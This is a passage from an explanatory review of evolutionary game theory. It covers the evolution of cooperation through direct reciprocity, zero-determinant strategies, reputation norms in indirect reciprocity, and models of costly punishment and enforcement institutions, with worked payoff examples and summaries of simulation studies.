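| Maynard Smith | The resident earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself | Fails, because of unconditional cooperators |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | The resident earns at least as much as the mutant against every third strategy | Fails, because tit for two tats does better against suspicious players |

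Many strategies besides tit for tat meet Bendor and Swistak's definition. Like the folk theorem, the definition allows stable outcomes ranging from full defection to full cooperation. To rank the strategies, Bendor and Swistak asked how large a share of the population each one needs to resist invaders. When δ is high, strategies that never defect first but retaliate immediately, such as tit for tat, need the smallest share.

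In the running example at δ = 0.9, constant defectors must make up more than 94 per cent of the population to keep out tit for tat. Tit for tat can withstand a much larger invasion. Suppose the invaders defect in the first round, use that defection to recognize each other, and then cooperate only among themselves. They earn 18 from each other and 3 from a tit-for-tat player. Tit for tat still holds its position if it makes up at least 53 per cent of the population.

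The negative result also fails if players sometimes make mistakes. Boyd (1989) pointed out in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that mistakes make every history occur occasionally, so a mutant can no longer differ from the established strategy only in situations that never arise. A strategy is then evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Both constant defection and a modified form of tit for tat meet this condition.

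*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that nobody can be perfectly certain to cooperate or to defect. If this unavoidable uncertainty is small enough, exactly three strategies that remember only one round are evolutionarily stable:

- constant defection;
- win-stay, lose-shift;
- "grudge", which means cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round.

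Only win-stay, lose-shift keeps cooperation going. Two grudge players stop cooperating after a single mistake and start again only if both make a mistake in the same round.

These results are compatible because they concern different threats. Boyd and Lorberbaum assume perfect play and let any combination of mutants appear. Bendor and Swistak ask whether selection lets a mutant spread, but García and van Veelen also let chance increase a mutant's share until a second mutant can exploit it. When players make mistakes, selection acts against such drift, but only weakly if mistakes are rare, because a mutant that behaves differently only after a mistake then loses very little. In a finite population, chance can outweigh that small loss. García and van Veelen note that Lindgren's 1991 simulations produced cycles even with mistakes.

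### Can a player force others to cooperate?

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised game theorists by showing that one player can fix the relationship between both players' payoffs, whatever the other does. They called such strategies "zero-determinant" after the determinants in their proof. One kind lets an extortioner take a fixed multiple of the partner's gains.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a formula for a simple extortioner. To earn χ times as much as the partner, a player never cooperates after a defection, and after a cooperative move cooperates with probability

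p = (b + χc)/(c + χb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, this probability is 0.6. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6y of them. The extortioner then averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y per round, and the partner averages 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y, so the extortioner earns three times as much for any y. The partner can raise their own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner earns 2.4 per round, more than the 2 that each would earn from mutual cooperation.

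Extortion works against a single partner who adapts, but it fails in an evolving population. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often. Each cooperates only 60 per cent as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates, so both earn 0.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied zero-determinant strategies of the opposite kind. Two generous players always end up cooperating with each other. If a partner defects, both players fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff, but the generous player falls further short. An example is a player who always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives 20 per cent of defections. For every 1.4 points that a defecting partner loses this way, the generous player loses 2.2. Your average payoff per round against each type looks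 like this:

| | Your partner extorts | Your partner is generous |
|---|---|---|
| You extort | 0 | 0.92 |
| You are generous | 0.31 | 2 |

The extortioner wins every match against the generous player, by 0.92 to 0.31. But as both columns show, a player earns more by being generous, whichever type the opponent is. A few generous players can therefore spread among extortioners, but not the other way around. Beating the opponent matters more than earning a high score only in very small populations. In a population of two, the extortioner has the higher score and is more likely to be copied. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten.

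A successful strategy can be only so generous. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no single mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral one. In a large population where payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if the generous player loses at most twice as much as the partner. For simple strategies like the one in the table, this means forgiving no more than about 29 per cent of defections, far below the two thirds at which a defector would do as well as a cooperator.

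Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each population started with extortion and could evolve any zero-determinant strategy. On average, they evolved to generosity. In further simulations that allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance, except when the populations were very small. But these strategies are a tiny fraction of all the possibilities, so the populations may still have spent most of their time near other strategies. A neutral mutant can also replace a robust strategy by drift, so generosity does not end the cycles.

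Extortion does better when the two sides belong to different populations, because extortioners then never interact with each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts evolved to extort them. In one case the hosts received more than 90 per cent of the gains.

The same logic may explain the results of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which people played against programs that used fixed extortionate or generous strategies. When the games were long and participants knew that they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Participants learned to cooperate with the programs but could not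 make them fairer.

### How much of the time do populations cooperate?

If no strategy lasts forever, the level of cooperation depends on how long each phase of the cycle lasts. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) compared types of equilibrium in simulations of social learning. How common each type became depended on how easily it arose and how well it resisted invasion.

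Many earlier simulations assumed that new strategies are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. This makes the calculations much faster, but it favours defection. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of reciprocators when nobody is around to exploit them.

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) shows how much depends on this assumption. In one of its models, 100 players chose between constant defection, unconditional cooperation and a generous tit for tat that forgives 10 per cent of defections. The cost of cooperating was 70 per cent of the benefit. When at most 0.4 per cent of players picked a new strategy at random in each generation, almost all players defected almost all the time. When about 2.5 to 6 per cent did so, most played generous tit for tat, and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative.

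Frequent mutation helps cooperation by repeatedly introducing reciprocators into populations of defectors, so they reach the threshold share sooner. It also keeps a few defectors in cooperative populations, which lowers the payoff from excessive leniency. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2.1, an unconditional cooperator loses 2.1 per round against a constant defector, while a generous tit-for-tat player loses only 0.21. If 5 per cent of the population defects, reciprocators earn about 0.09 more per round than unconditional cooperators, so the two no longer tie and selection opposes the drift to unconditional cooperation.

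Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed that this drift was the problem by replacing the model's unconditional cooperators with a second copy of constant defection. Although new strategies were now twice as likely to be defectors, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended this work in August 2026 to much larger populations and many more games. In each generation, every player picks a random partner for an infinitely repeated game, and each player's payoffs are added up. Then everyone may change strategy. With probability μ, the mutation rate, a player adopts a new random strategy. Otherwise the player looks at someone else, chosen at random, and copies that person's strategy with probability

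1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_R − π_F)/2)).

Here π_R is the other person's total payoff, π_F is the player's own, and β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. If the totals are equal, the player copies the other person half the time. With β = 10, this rises to 92 per cent if the other person's total is 0.5 higher.

Nowak tested this process on 289 games, covering prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts and harmony games. Strategies could use the last two rounds, which requires 16 probabilities of cooperating. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, populations reached the highest possible average payoff in all 289 games. In some, this meant taking turns defecting rather than always cooperating. Strategies that remember only one round also succeeded in every prisoner's dilemma, but failed in most snowdrift games, where players got stuck in long, unequal spells of one cooperating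 and the other defecting.

Population size mattered most when cooperation brought little gain. In the donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95, a cooperator gives up 2.85 so that the other player gets 3, and two cooperators each gain 0.15 per round. When players remembered the previous two rounds and the ratio was just above 0.95, the median cooperation rate was 54 per cent among 100 players, 97 per cent among 1,000 and 99 per cent among 10,000.

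Nowak also measured how long each phase lasted for strategies that remember one round, at a ratio of 0.95. A cooperative phase began when more than 90 per cent of moves were cooperative and ended when fewer than 70 per cent were. With 1,000 players and β = 100, populations spent over 90 per cent of the time in cooperative phases at any mutation rate between 0.03 and 4 per cent.

Cooperation still collapsed from time to time, usually because reciprocators had become too lenient. At β = 10, cooperative phases among 1,000 players lasted up to about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. Among 100 players, more mutation only shortened the cooperative phases. Nowak attributes the difference to the diverse community of strategies that a large population can hold, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Mutation had an even greater effect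 on phases of defection, which lasted around 100,000 generations when mutations were very rare but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent.

These simulations show what one kind of evolutionary process can do, but not that populations in general will cooperate. Nowak's process needs fairly strong selection, yet if selection is too strong, populations get trapped in defection. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.99, cooperation failed in populations smaller than about 2,500, and at a ratio between 0.997 and 0.998, it collapsed even among 10,000 players. The games were also extremely long. The results hardly changed when each game had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after every round, but games still averaged 1,000 rounds with the same partner.

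The most questionable assumption may be about how new strategies arise. In the main simulations, each probability in a new strategy had a two-in-three chance of being almost 0 or almost 1. This made clear-cut rules such as tit for tat easy to find. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly instead, populations reached the maximum payoff in only a few games. Every new strategy was also independent of the one it replaced, whereas people often adjust what they already do. Nowak cites two earlier studies that both found cooperation less likely when new strategies resembled old ones.

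## Can reputation sustain cooperation between strangers?

Tit for tat doesn't work between two people who will never meet again, but other people may learn how they treated each other. If Ann helps Bob and Carol hears about it, Carol may later help Ann, even though Ann has never helped her. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, meaning cooperation that depends on how a person has treated others. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money, because the person who repays a favour need not be the one who received it.

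### How much must people know about each other?

In the usual model, two strangers meet at random. One is the donor, who can pay c, and the other is the recipient, who gains b if the donor pays. Nowak's simplest version has two types of player. Defectors never help. Cooperators help unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and they know the recipient's reputation with probability q. If each player is the donor once and the recipient once, the payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 are these:

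| You | Your partner | Your payoff | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | b − c | 2 | 2 |
| Defector | Cooperator | b(1 − q) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Cooperator | Defector | −c(1 − q) | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Defector | Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare defector among cooperators does worse than they do if b − c is greater than b(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > c/b.

For reputation to sustain cooperation in the running example, people must know a stranger's reputation more than one third of the time. This is the condition for tit for tat with q in place of δ, and the same substitution gives the share of cooperators needed under random pairing. Indirect reciprocity does not require two people to meet more than once, so it can work in a town where direct reciprocity cannot.

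The calculation assumes that only defectors have bad reputations. But a cooperator who refuses to help a defector is doing what a defector does, and onlookers have to decide whether that refusal should damage the cooperator's reputation.

### Should refusing a defector count against you?

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave the first well-known answer. Under image scoring, helping raises a person's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient was. In the simplest version, a person counts as good if they helped last time and bad if they refused, and donors help only good recipients.

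Suppose Ann meets Dan, a known defector. Whether she should help him depends on what a good reputation is worth, which Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate for a range of norms in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Under image scoring, it is worth b, the benefit of being helped once, because Ann's reputation lasts until she is next a donor and on average she will be a recipient once before then. If she refuses Dan, she saves 1 now but loses 3 later. She does better by helping him, as does everyone else who meets him, so Dan can keep defecting and still receive help.

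Image scoring also works badly when people make mistakes. If Ann refuses Bob by accident, the next donor refuses Ann and loses their own good reputation, so another donor refuses them in turn. Suppose everyone follows the rule but onlookers misjudge one action in a hundred. If a share h of the population has a good reputation, the share after everyone's next turn as donor is 0.99h + 0.01(1 − h). The share stays constant only at one half, so cooperation eventually falls to 50 per cent.

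Under standing, onlookers also consider whom Ann refused. She loses her good name if she refuses a good person, but not if she refuses Dan. So the two rules reach opposite verdicts on the same act. After Ann refuses Dan, image scorers refuse to help her, while people who use standing help her as before. The next table compares four simple rules, including two that are harder on people who help defectors:

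| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, a player who refuses a good person still saves 1 and loses 3, but one who refuses Dan saves 1 and loses nothing. Refusal therefore punishes defectors without any loss to the person who refuses, whereas somebody has to pay to impose a fine. Mistakes also do little damage, because players who follow simple standing or stern judging can always act in a way that deserves a good reputation. If onlookers misjudge one action in a hundred, 99 per cent of people have a good reputation.

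Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for successful rules in 2004 and 2006. They let the verdict depend on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation, which allows 256 ways of judging. Eight of these, the "leading eight", sustain almost full cooperation when errors are rare and resist every rare mutant as long as b is greater than c. All eight agree on these points:

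- anyone who helps a good person becomes or stays good, so a bad person can make amends;
- anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad;
- a good person can refuse a bad one and stay good.

The eight norms differ in the reputation they assign to a good donor who helps a bad person, and to a bad donor who helps or refuses a bad person. They include simple standing and stern judging.

Errors raise the benefit needed to sustain cooperation, but not by much. Glynatsi and colleagues consider three kinds of error: onlookers assign the wrong reputation, intended help fails to arrive, and a refusal looks like help. If each happens 10 per cent of the time, simple standing and stern judging are stable when b/c exceeds 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.54. In the running example, b/c is 3, well above this threshold.

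### What happens when people disagree?

These results assume that everyone has the same opinion of Ann. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) instead models people who judge for themselves, see only some of what happens and sometimes get it wrong. Most of the leading eight then failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation.

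One mistaken opinion leads to others. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all follow the same rule for judging people, and all think well of each other. Bob helps Ann, but Carol misreads what happened and decides that Bob is bad. When Carol next meets Bob, she refuses to help him, which she considers justified. Ann and Bob see her refuse someone they consider good, so both now think badly of her.

How far such disagreement spreads depends on the rule. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, analysed all 16 rules that use the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Stern judging is never stable, however rare the errors. If two onlookers who use it disagree about Bob, they also disagree about Ann, whether she helps him or refuses. Disagreements accumulate until half the population thinks well of any given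 person, even someone who never helps. In the running example, people who use stern judging then earn 1 on average, while a defector among them earns 1.5.

Simple standing avoids this because Ann earns a good reputation by helping Bob, whatever the onlookers think of him. When b = 3, c = 1 and one judgement in ten is wrong, none of the other 15 rules can invade it. Shunning can be stable too, but only in a narrow range of conditions, and people who use it hardly ever help.

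In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), the same two researchers extended the analysis to all of the leading eight. What matters most is how onlookers judge help given to a bad person:

| Verdict on helping a bad person | Rules | Cooperation when misjudgements are rare | Resistance to invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, if the donor was good | Four, including simple standing | Almost full | Keeps out defectors, but unconditional cooperators only if b/c is below 2 |
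| Bad if the donor was good, good if the donor was bad | Two | About 80% | Stable over a wider range |
| Always bad | Two, including stern judging | At most 50% | Defectors invade unless b/c is very high, and always invade stern judging |

The two rules in the middle row let some disagreement spread, but people whom others see as bad can regain everyone's good opinion by helping anyone at all. The advantage of these rules is that people can use them to detect unconditional cooperators, who sometimes help people they should refuse.

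That matters in the running example, where b/c is 3. Suppose almost everyone uses simple standing and each onlooker misjudges one action in a hundred. To a close approximation, these are the average payoffs from one turn as donor and one as recipient:

| Strategy | Share of people who think well of this player | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uses simple standing | 98% | 1.96 |
| Means to help everyone, but sometimes takes a good person for a bad one and refuses | 98% | 1.95 |
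| Helps everyone without fail | 99% | 1.97 |
| Never helps | 3% | 0.09 |

The two papers seem to disagree because they tested different mutants, shown in the middle two rows. Those in the first paper try to think well of everyone but make the same misjudgements as other people, and they do slightly worse than the residents. Those in the second ignore reputations altogether and do slightly better, because they never lose their good name by refusing someone whom others consider good. Unconditional cooperators could only drift into a population of tit-for-tat players, but here selection favours them, at least while they are rare. If they become common enough, defectors can then invade.

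Hilbe and colleagues had found that simple standing failed in their simulations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their different result to the test they used. They checked only whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents, whereas the simulations also let mutants spread by chance, as in the indirect invasions of the repeated game.

### What could keep opinions together?

The most direct remedy is to make information public, as some merchant communities did, so that everyone at least shares the same errors. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) places public and private judgement on a single scale based on how strongly people's opinions of the same person are correlated. If opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. But people don't need an official record, because a tolerant rule such as simple standing brings their opinions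 closer together by itself.

Gossip can also spread opinions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki cite estimates that two thirds of human conversation involves reputations and gossip. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had people play four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about their group members to those members' future partners. With this option, people contributed and earned more, and were more trusting and trustworthy in a later game.

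But gossips can lie, which limits how far gossip can promote cooperation (*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*). In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) mention two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it. The q in the basic condition is then close to zero, even if people gossip a lot.

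Another remedy is to keep a finer record than "good" or "bad". Laura Schmid and colleagues proposed this in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). In their model, people give each other scores and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. If Bob is well above it, one misjudgement lowers his score without changing how anyone treats him, and later good deeds make up the loss. With this scoring, four of the leading eight were robust to private and unreliable information. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also replaces the two labels with a continuous scale. In that model too, the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how a good person who helps a bad one is judged.

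Forgiving people at random does little to sustain cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* simulated two kinds of generosity. When people sometimes judged a bad person to be good, they disagreed more about reputations and let defectors into the population. When they sometimes helped a person they considered bad, cooperation increased under a few of the leading eight, but it was never complete. Simple standing works better because onlookers all excuse the same acts.

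Random forgiveness repairs image scoring in a limited sense. Under generous scoring, which Glynatsi and colleagues also analyse, some people keep their good reputation after refusing to help. If two thirds of refusers do and onlookers make no other errors, a refusal saves 1 and loses an average of one third of 3, which is also 1. Players then earn the same whatever they do, so they have no reason either to stop or to keep discriminating between good and bad people, and other strategies can drift in. A bias towards thinking well of people works similarly. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, optimism can help cooperators under image scoring, but under simple standing with public reputations it leads people to help defectors. Extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both destroy cooperation, because verdicts then carry no information.

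Most of this theory concerns pairs, but some recent work, such as *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), extends it to larger groups. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, all of the leading eight could sustain substantial cooperation if people judged groups by moderate standards. With relaxed standards, cooperation did not evolve when it brought only small gains.

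### Do people act on reputations?

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first experiment on indirect reciprocity. Students played six rounds in groups of about ten. In each round, a donor saw how often a recipient had helped others, then chose whether to give up one or two Swiss francs so that the recipient received four. The students knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so they could not expect direct repayment. On average, recipients who received help had better records of helping others than those who did not. Even donors who rarely helped tended to do so when the recipient had a good record.

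This shows that people reward helpfulness, but image scoring and standing both predict that. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to tell them apart, and the players' behaviour was closer to image scoring. People may find standing too hard to track, since they have to remember whom each person refused and what the refused person had done before. Glynatsi and colleagues describe the later evidence on whether people excuse those who refuse defectors as mixed, although they find that people mostly behave in line with the other principles of the leading eight. If people do blame those who refuse defectors, they may not be using the rules that work best in theory.

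The best-known field evidence comes from a California scheme to prevent blackouts, which Erez Yoeli and colleagues studied with an electricity company. *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013) reports the results for 2,413 people. Residents could volunteer for a device that reduced their air conditioning when demand was high. Some signed up on a public sheet under their own names, and others used an anonymous code. About three times as many volunteered when their neighbours could see their names, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment. The experiment shows that people cooperate more when others are watching, but not that neighbours later rewarded the volunteers. Some people may have signed up only to avoid embarrassment.

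### Can strangers cooperate without reputations?

People who have received help might sustain cooperation by helping someone else in turn. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) shows why this fails by itself. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by c, and a fraction h of these people feel grateful enough to help at any time. Helping then lowers their average payoff by hc, but they help defectors as often as they help each other. With h = 0.5 and c = 1, their average payoff is 0.5 lower than that of defectors in any mixture of the two groups. They can survive only if other people in the population act on reputations.

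The economist Michihiro Kandori found a harsher solution in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, then defects against everyone. Players don't need to recognize each other or know what happened in other people's games. A single defection spreads distrust through the community until others defect against the person who started it.

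Suppose 1,000 people play the donation game in new random pairs every round, and one of them defects. Anyone who meets a defector defects from then on, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. After five rounds, 97 per cent of people still cooperate, but after ten only about 36 per cent do, and after twelve about 2 per cent. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first defector earns more in each of the first nine or so rounds than they would have by cooperating, and less in each round after that. Defecting first is therefore unprofitable if the chance of another round is at least about 0.89. For a million people, the threshold rises only to about 0.95, because defection takes just ten more rounds to spread. If the same two people kept meeting, a chance of one third would be enough.

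The threat also has to be credible. Someone whose partner has just defected could keep cooperating, which would slow the collapse and leave more cooperators to meet later. Kandori's result therefore requires that players be patient and that the loss from cooperating with a defector be large enough, given the size of the community, that the victim prefers to defect too.

Even then, the arrangement cannot survive mistakes. If each of the 1,000 players defects by accident only once in 10,000 moves, there will be an accidental defection about every ten rounds, and within another ten or so most people will have stopped cooperating for good. In a larger community, the first accident comes sooner. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a community can recover if everyone sees the same random signal and treats it as a cue to start cooperating again.

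## How can costly punishment evolve?

In the donation game, a player can respond to a defector by refusing to help that one person. This is harder in a group, because a public good reaches every member. In the four-player public goods game, three contributors who share a group with one defector earn 24 tokens each, while the defector earns 44. If the three stop contributing in protest, all four earn 20, so each protester loses 4 tokens. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) cites models in which this kind of reciprocity is unlikely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten.

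Peer punishment, which means paying to reduce another group member's earnings, lets contributors single out the defector. Suppose that each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. A member who withholds 20 tokens gains 12, so four tokens of punishment cancel the gain, and five leave a lone defector with 29 tokens instead of the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

### The second-order free-rider problem

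Someone has to spend those five tokens. If one of the three contributors does, the earnings are these:

| | Nobody punishes | One contributor punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 44 | 29 |
| Contributor who punishes | 24 | 19 |
| Each other contributor | 24 | 24 |

The other two contributors are second-order free riders, who cooperate but let someone else pay for punishment. If the defector contributes from then on, everyone earns 32 per round, including the two who paid nothing to punish. Punishment is therefore itself a public good. If successful strategies spread, second-order free riders should replace punishers, and defectors can then return.

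Punishing people who fail to punish raises the same problem, because that punishment is also costly and individuals do better by leaving it to others. Non-punishers are also hard to identify when everyone contributes, because nobody has a reason to punish. Punishers and second-order free riders then behave alike and earn the same, so the free riders' share can grow by chance, just as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players.

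Punishers do even worse when they are rare. A lone punisher among three defectors contributes 20 tokens, gets 8 back and spends 15 on punishing the other three, ending up with −7. The defectors end up with 13 each, and people in groups without a punisher keep 20. An explanation of costly punishment therefore has to show how punishers became common as well as how they survive once they are.

### Why is punishing cheap once most people cooperate?

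In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson pointed out an important difference between contributing and punishing. Contributing always costs 12 tokens, but a punisher's extra cost depends on how many defectors there are to punish. If each punisher spends five tokens on every defector in the group, the average costs are these:

| Share of defectors among the other three members | Cost of contributing | Extra cost of punishing |
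|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 12 | 0.15 |

In the last row, punishers are behind second-order free riders by less than half of 1 per cent of their income. When the gap is this small, even a weak force that favours punishers can keep them common.

The four researchers proposed that competition between groups provides this force. They simulated 128 groups, one of which started with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. People tended to copy those who earned more, and some moved between groups. Sometimes two groups came into conflict, and the more cooperative one was more likely to win. Copies of its members then replaced the losers. This process sustained cooperation only in very small groups when there was no punishment, but in much larger ones when there was.

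This kind of group selection depends on lasting differences between groups. Migration makes groups more alike, and punishers are less likely to become common by chance in a large group than in a small one. Cooperation in the simulations therefore declined with larger groups or more frequent migration.

Henrich and Boyd had earlier found another weak force that could protect punishers. People often copy whatever most others do, as well as copying those who do best. Let p be the share of people who follow some practice, D its payoff advantage on a scale from −1 to 1, and α the weight that people give to the majority. The practice then spreads according to

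change in p = p(1 − p) × [(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)].

The last term is positive when more than half of the population follows the practice and negative when fewer do. If nobody punishes, cooperating has the worst possible payoff on this scale, D = −1. Conformity can then preserve cooperation only if α is above one half. But if α were that high, no new practice could spread, however useful, because conformity would always outweigh the practice's higher payoff.

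Conformity can preserve punishment much more easily. If nearly everyone means to contribute, punishers have to act only when someone defects by mistake. The weight on conformity then has to exceed only about

error rate × (cost of punishing / cost of being punished).

If people fail to contribute one time in a hundred and punishment costs the punisher a third of what it costs the target, α must be above about 0.3 per cent.

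Even weaker conformity is enough if people also punish those who fail to punish. This second level of punishment is needed only when one person defects by mistake and another mistakenly fails to punish them. Each further level is needed still more rarely, so at some level even the slightest conformity outweighs the cost of punishing. Once people reliably punish at that level, punishing at the level below becomes the better strategy, and so on down to contributing.

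However, conformity protects whatever is common, so it keeps punishers rare where few people punish. Henrich and Boyd therefore add a second step, cultural group selection, in which groups that happen to have cooperative norms do better and their norms spread to other groups. They doubt that genetic group selection could do the same, because too many genes flow between human populations. Customs can stay different despite migration if newcomers adopt the local ones.

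### How can punishers get started?

A punisher can avoid heavy losses by waiting for support. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups whose members can first send a costly signal that they are willing to punish. Each punisher contributes and punishes only if the number of others who have signalled reaches a threshold, such as three. Otherwise the punisher defects like everyone else and loses only the cost of the signal.

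Punishing together also lowers the cost to each punisher, because a badly outnumbered target can do little harm to them. In the main version of the model, the total cost of punishing a defector is inversely proportional to the number of punishers. If a lone punisher had to spend five tokens, two would spend 1.25 each and three about 0.56 each.

This arrangement stops second-order free riders from taking over. In a group with exactly four punishers and a threshold of three, all four are needed. If one quit, punishment would end and so would cooperation, so the quitter would lose too. In a group with more punishers than necessary, a punisher does better by leaving the punishing to others. The two effects balance at a stable mixture of punishers and second-order free riders.

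Boyd, Gintis and Bowles calculated results for groups of 18 that lasted 25 rounds on average. When groups formed at random, rare punishers died out because each was usually the only one in its group, so the signal had a cost but brought no benefit. Slight kinship could change this. With an average relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for foraging bands, rare punishers could spread if the benefit of contributing was four times the cost and no more than four punishers were needed, but not if the benefit was only twice the cost.

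The signal has to require enough sacrifice to deter liars, who would signal and then let others do the punishing. If acting together did not reduce the burden of punishing, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people learn to coordinate. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more people joined in. Each group passed on advice or some of its members to the next, and coordinated punishment of defectors developed over successive groups.

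Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers can also emerge if people are free to stay out of the joint project. In their simulations, five people at a time were drawn from a population of 100. They could join a public goods game or earn a safe income of 1 on their own. Each participant could contribute 1, which was tripled and divided among all participants. Participants each earned 2 if everyone contributed and 0 if no one did.

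Without punishers, this population cycles through defecting, staying out and contributing. When most people defect, staying out is better. Once most people stay out, the few who join play in very small groups. With only two participants, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, so contributing is worthwhile. Contributors then multiply and groups grow. With five participants, a contributor gets back only 0.6 per unit, and defectors take over again.

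Punishers can enter the cycle while defectors are scarce and punishing costs almost nothing. Once common, they keep defectors out until ordinary contributors replace them by drift. When new strategies are rare, the population spends its time as follows:

| Rules of the game | Punishers | Other contributors | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
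| Voluntary, defectors can be punished | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |
| Compulsory, defectors can be punished | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |

More coercion can lead to less cooperation, because fining people who stay out makes it harder for punishers to get started. Fining second-order free riders makes little difference, because punishers, second-order free riders and defectors are rarely all present at once. Hauert and colleagues also noted that experimental evidence for punishment of second-order free riders seemed to be lacking.

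The model applies only to projects that people can opt out of by giving up the benefits. It doesn't cover protecting the climate, since nobody can opt out of its effects. A hunter who stays at home but eats the meat others bring back to camp hasn't opted out, so he counts as a defector. People must also do better by staying out than by joining a group of defectors, and two contributors must be able to gain as much per head as a large group. That rules out projects such as irrigation canals, where two people could achieve very little.

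Many communities pay an enforcer instead of punishing defectors themselves. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) models this as a fund to which people contribute before the joint project begins. Second-order free riders are then visible even when nobody defects, because they haven't paid into the fund.

This visibility matters because it lets the enforcer fine people who don't pay into the fund, as well as defectors. When the enforcer fines both, supporters of the fund take over almost completely, even in competition with peer punishers. When it fines only defectors, supporters make up just a seventh of the population in the long run. But supporters have to pay the enforcer even when there is nobody to punish. In the simulations, each paid 0.7, so members of a fully cooperative group earned 1.3 instead of the 2 that peer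 punishers would earn. As before, this works only if people can opt out. When participation was compulsory, defectors took over.

### Do punishers need group selection?

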